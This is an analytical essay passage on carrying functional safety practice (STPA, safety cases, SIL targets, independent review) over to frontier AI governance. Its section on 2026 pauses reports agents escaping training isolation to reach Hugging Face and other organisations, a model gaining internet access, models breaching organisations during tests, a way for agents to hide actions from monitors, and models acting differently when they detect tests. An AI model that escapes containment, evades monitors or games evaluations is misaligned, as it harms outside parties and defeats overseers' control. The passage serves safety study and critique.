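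Functional safety practice carries over to general-purpose models only one use at a time. Dobbe uses Leveson's phrase "curse of flexibility" to describe how developers, unconstrained by physical limits, keep adding functions to software until nobody can say what it should do. He considers large language models unsafe by design for this reason. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron.

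Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a chip without knowing which car it will go into, if the supplier states its assumptions about the car and the car maker checks them. A model developer could state its assumptions in the same way, for example that a person approves every payment. But this method carries over only partly, because a language model lacks the precise specification that a chip has. Dobbe himself says it would be naive to expect system safety methods to apply to AI straightforwardly.

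Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried one of these methods on a hypothetical AI company. The company's research agent has access to confidential code, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The scenario came from a published safety case sketch in which other models and people check the agent's work. Mylius noted that real companies mention workshops and expert discussions in their published frameworks but describe no systematic way of finding hazards.

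He listed six possible losses and worked from a set of 18 hazards, then concentrated on one of them, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. For each command that a person or program could give, he asked what would happen if it was missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong length. For the order to shut the agent down, this gives four cases:

- The team does not shut it down during a leak.
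- The team shuts it down when there is no leak.
- The team shuts it down too late.
- The team keeps it shut down after fixing the problem.

Another dangerous case was a human auditor approving malicious work. Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. He demonstrated the method only on a scenario, so his study cannot show how many real accidents it would prevent. He also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time on an STPA of an online service. They found defects whose early removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate also has a limitation, since it relies on hindsight, but the analysis took little staff time.

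### What developers have adopted

The most common borrowed idea is a threshold that triggers extra safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks what its models can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches "High" capability, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, meaning it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, it also needs safeguards during development.

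In functional safety terms, these thresholds deal mainly with severity. They define how much damage a model could do but, unlike a SIL, set no limit on how often its safeguards may fail. OpenAI also tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria, including that it is measurable. A severe danger that nobody can measure yet would therefore not qualify, although OpenAI has a separate research list for less developed concerns, such as models that undermine their safeguards.

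New laws have added more familiar paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on assessing severe risks. It covers the models OpenAI has released, but it covers internally used models only "in some cases".

The three early frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set conditions under which companies would halt development if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), also called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the main risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the company, as a safety engineer would.

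In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around risk reports and safety roadmaps, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by a careful company may just let a careless one get ahead, which is a serious argument for such a condition. But the condition makes the limit depend on what competitors do, whereas a car maker can't keep selling defective brakes even if a rival's brakes are worse.

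Safety cases came into AI through proposals such as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which holds that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety researchers at the University of York think later work kept the term but dropped much of the practice behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with tests as one part of the evidence. In many AI safety cases, by contrast, the argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous.

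They give an example in which test results are offered as direct support for a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument for why the tests are enough. They conclude, convincingly, that if AI developers do not use the techniques that made safety cases work in nuclear power and aviation, the record of those industries is no reason to trust an AI safety case.

OpenAI has since applied part of the argument to training. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns from rewards, but they don't cover deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitting that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also recommend tamper-proof records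 of what agents do, and an alarm that alerts a person and automatically pauses the affected run.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These changes partly answer the York criticism, because developers now have to produce evidence before the model is finished. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

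OpenAI has been less willing to give outsiders a veto. In September it proposed international technical standards for advanced AI, but according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (InfoCom, 2026), it did not intend them as licences, compulsory pre-release checks or model approvals. Each government would decide whether to make the standards law. Until one does, an outside evaluator can criticise a model but cannot block its release. The evaluator therefore has even less formal power than an ISO 26262 assessor, who can at least recommend rejection within a required process.

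### Pauses and incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work on advanced models in 2026. Pre-training, in the last row of the table, is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

| When | What stopped | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Staff access to an OpenAI model for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed | OpenAI added tests and monitoring, then restored limited access |
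| August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a new model had critical hacking abilities | OpenAI strengthened isolation and monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training had gained limited internet access | OpenAI tested its defences, fixed weaknesses and resumed |
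| By November | Pre-training of new Anthropic models, delayed by six weeks | Anthropic said its decision was independent of any safety incidents | – |

Under the August changes, staff are expected to pause any activity that causes a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). INSAG-4, the nuclear safety guide, treats unexplained readings in much the same way. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

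A rule of this kind needs a fast alarm, and OpenAI's seems to have worked in September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. This is the best evidence that the company had learned from July, because the event was new. OpenAI had also replayed the July incident through its new monitoring, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. That result is weaker evidence, because engineers who have studied an incident for weeks can be expected to catch it the second time, as Uber's engineers did in simulation.

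A model can still escape even when monitors detect it. The September model got out even though OpenAI had spent August strengthening its barriers. During the pause that followed, the company had agents attack its defences and closed the further ways out they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports the company's modest, and therefore more believable, claim that it found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing.

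OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were ready. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in its internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. A company that followed the nuclear model would have asked people outside the chain of command to check the repairs before restarting.

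OpenAI and Anthropic have a better record on disclosure than Cruise. OpenAI published accounts of the incidents and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the Hugging Face incident was probably far from isolated. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months late. Both companies still largely chose what to disclose and when.

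The pause by July shows why machine learning developers distrust long analysis before use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company's existing tests had missed the failures, which appeared only when staff used the model for real work. It concludes that the experience supported iterative deployment, the company's term for releasing in stages and learning from each. This is a good argument for a limited trial, as long as any failures affect only people who agreed to take part, and Hugging Face had not agreed.

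A company that stops also falls behind its competitors. On 30 November, OpenAI cited what it lost by pausing in September as a reason for common standards (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Under its proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before their models cross agreed levels of capability. The first level would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

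OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and there are *N* pieces,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*]

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is an average, like a benchmark score, so it cannot show that a model is safe. OpenAI proposes using it only to decide when a developer must provide more evidence, which is a reasonable use for an average. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.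 Outsiders also cannot verify the figures, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

### Drifting towards failure while following the rules

Reviews and thresholds may offer less protection than they appear to. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards disaster. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but it seemed more normal each time the shuttle came back safely. By Challenger's last launch, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that launching was unsafe.

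The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before that launch. By the same reasoning as for test hours, that record cannot rule out a risk of nearly 12 percent per flight.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift and see all of them in AI companies. Competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Each release that ends without disaster makes the next seem safer. Divisions between teams keep warnings from reaching the people who make decisions. Outside oversight weakens, or in AI has hardly begun, because companies write, run and enforce most of their own tests.

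The drift can pass through a proper review. Suppose a company tests every new model for a dangerous behaviour and accepts a rate up to one and a half times the previous model's. If the first model shows the behaviour in 1 percent of tests and each successor reaches the allowed maximum, the sixth successor will show it in more than 11 percent, even though every reviewer followed the procedure. Functional safety protects against this with tolerable risk, a fixed limit set in advance by people outside the project. In this example, a 3 percent limit would have stopped the third successor.

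The evidence that AI companies are drifting is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues studied three disasters, including the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and say that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also admit that departures of safety researchers and revisions to policies are as consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions as with drift.

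They do propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. A company that is learning would change its policies after new safety information, while one that is drifting would loosen them in response to competition. Anthropic's change in February fits drifting, since it makes a pause depend on the company's lead. OpenAI's stricter training rules after July fit learning. Two changes are too few to show which is happening overall, but researchers could classify every published revision this way and see which pattern is more common.

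Barkett and colleagues base their recommendations on the four causes. They recommend that the people who can halt a release not answer to the people who want to ship it, that a model move to the next stage only on positive evidence of safety, and that companies answer safety objections in writing. They also want an independent investigator like the NTSB, which publishes its findings in full, and an anonymous system for reporting near misses. The investigator and the reporting system would help even if there is no drift, because companies train their models in similar ways and may well repeat each other's mistakes.

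### Unknown hazards, unknown rates and selective analogies

Engineers who doubt that any functional safety practice can work for general-purpose models usually point first to the hazard list. No hazard list for a car is complete, but a narrow ODD keeps the gaps small. A language model accepts almost any request, and an agent can combine thousands of small actions in ways nobody has considered.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by limiting what a model can affect. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This is close to inherently safe design, because a model with no connection cannot attack an outside computer. Engineers have to show that the barrier holds, but they don't have to list everything the model might do online. This protection is unavailable when customers want an agent that can use the internet.

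Failure rates are harder to establish. To show that an agent does something seriously unauthorised in fewer than one task in 10 million, a company needs about 30 million representative tasks without such an event. A popular agent might complete that many in a few weeks, but the tasks change as customers find new uses, and the company has to restart the count whenever it retrains the model. A record without violations is also good evidence only if the monitors would have detected them, and METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide some violations.

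This arithmetic is even less reliable when models can recognise a test. Under the guidelines that The Indian Express describes, developers should track whether models detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the tests no longer represent real use, and even a million clean results may provide no evidence of how it behaves outside the laboratory.

The functions that protect people from a model are much easier to assess than the model itself. An emergency stop for an AI agent has a fixed purpose, whatever the agent is doing when someone presses it. If a company ran 3,000 realistic drills and the stop worked every time, it could claim with 95 percent confidence that the stop fails on fewer than about one demand in 1,000, the upper limit for SIL 3. The stop would still need the redundancy and careful development that IEC 61508 requires, and the drills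 would have to include difficult cases. Engineers can do all of this with ordinary functional safety methods, without specifying what the model is for.

Sceptics also object that advocates choose convenient comparisons. Aviation offers both a reassuring example, the accident record of airliners, and an alarming one, the 737 MAX. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some concern bombs and others reactors, treaties or the secrecy of wartime physicists, so "the nuclear analogy" is several analogies. The works on domestic safety regulation, which are closest to functional safety, present a quite optimistic view of governments' ability to build on proven methods.

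Hatz also lists large differences: software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, AI changes faster, and people disagree about its dangers far more than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. She argues that a comparison can still be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. However, she excluded works that made no recommendations for AI governance, which could easily have removed papers that found nothing to learn from nuclear history. Her review may therefore make the field look more favourable to the analogy than it is.

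A comparison with an older industry is more convincing when it explains why a practice worked there. Downer argues that airliners became reliable partly because manufacturers kept to stable designs for decades. AI developers replace their designs every few months, so they cannot assume that aviation's failure rates apply to their own systems. Independent review works because people with a deadline are poor judges of their own product, which is also true in AI development.
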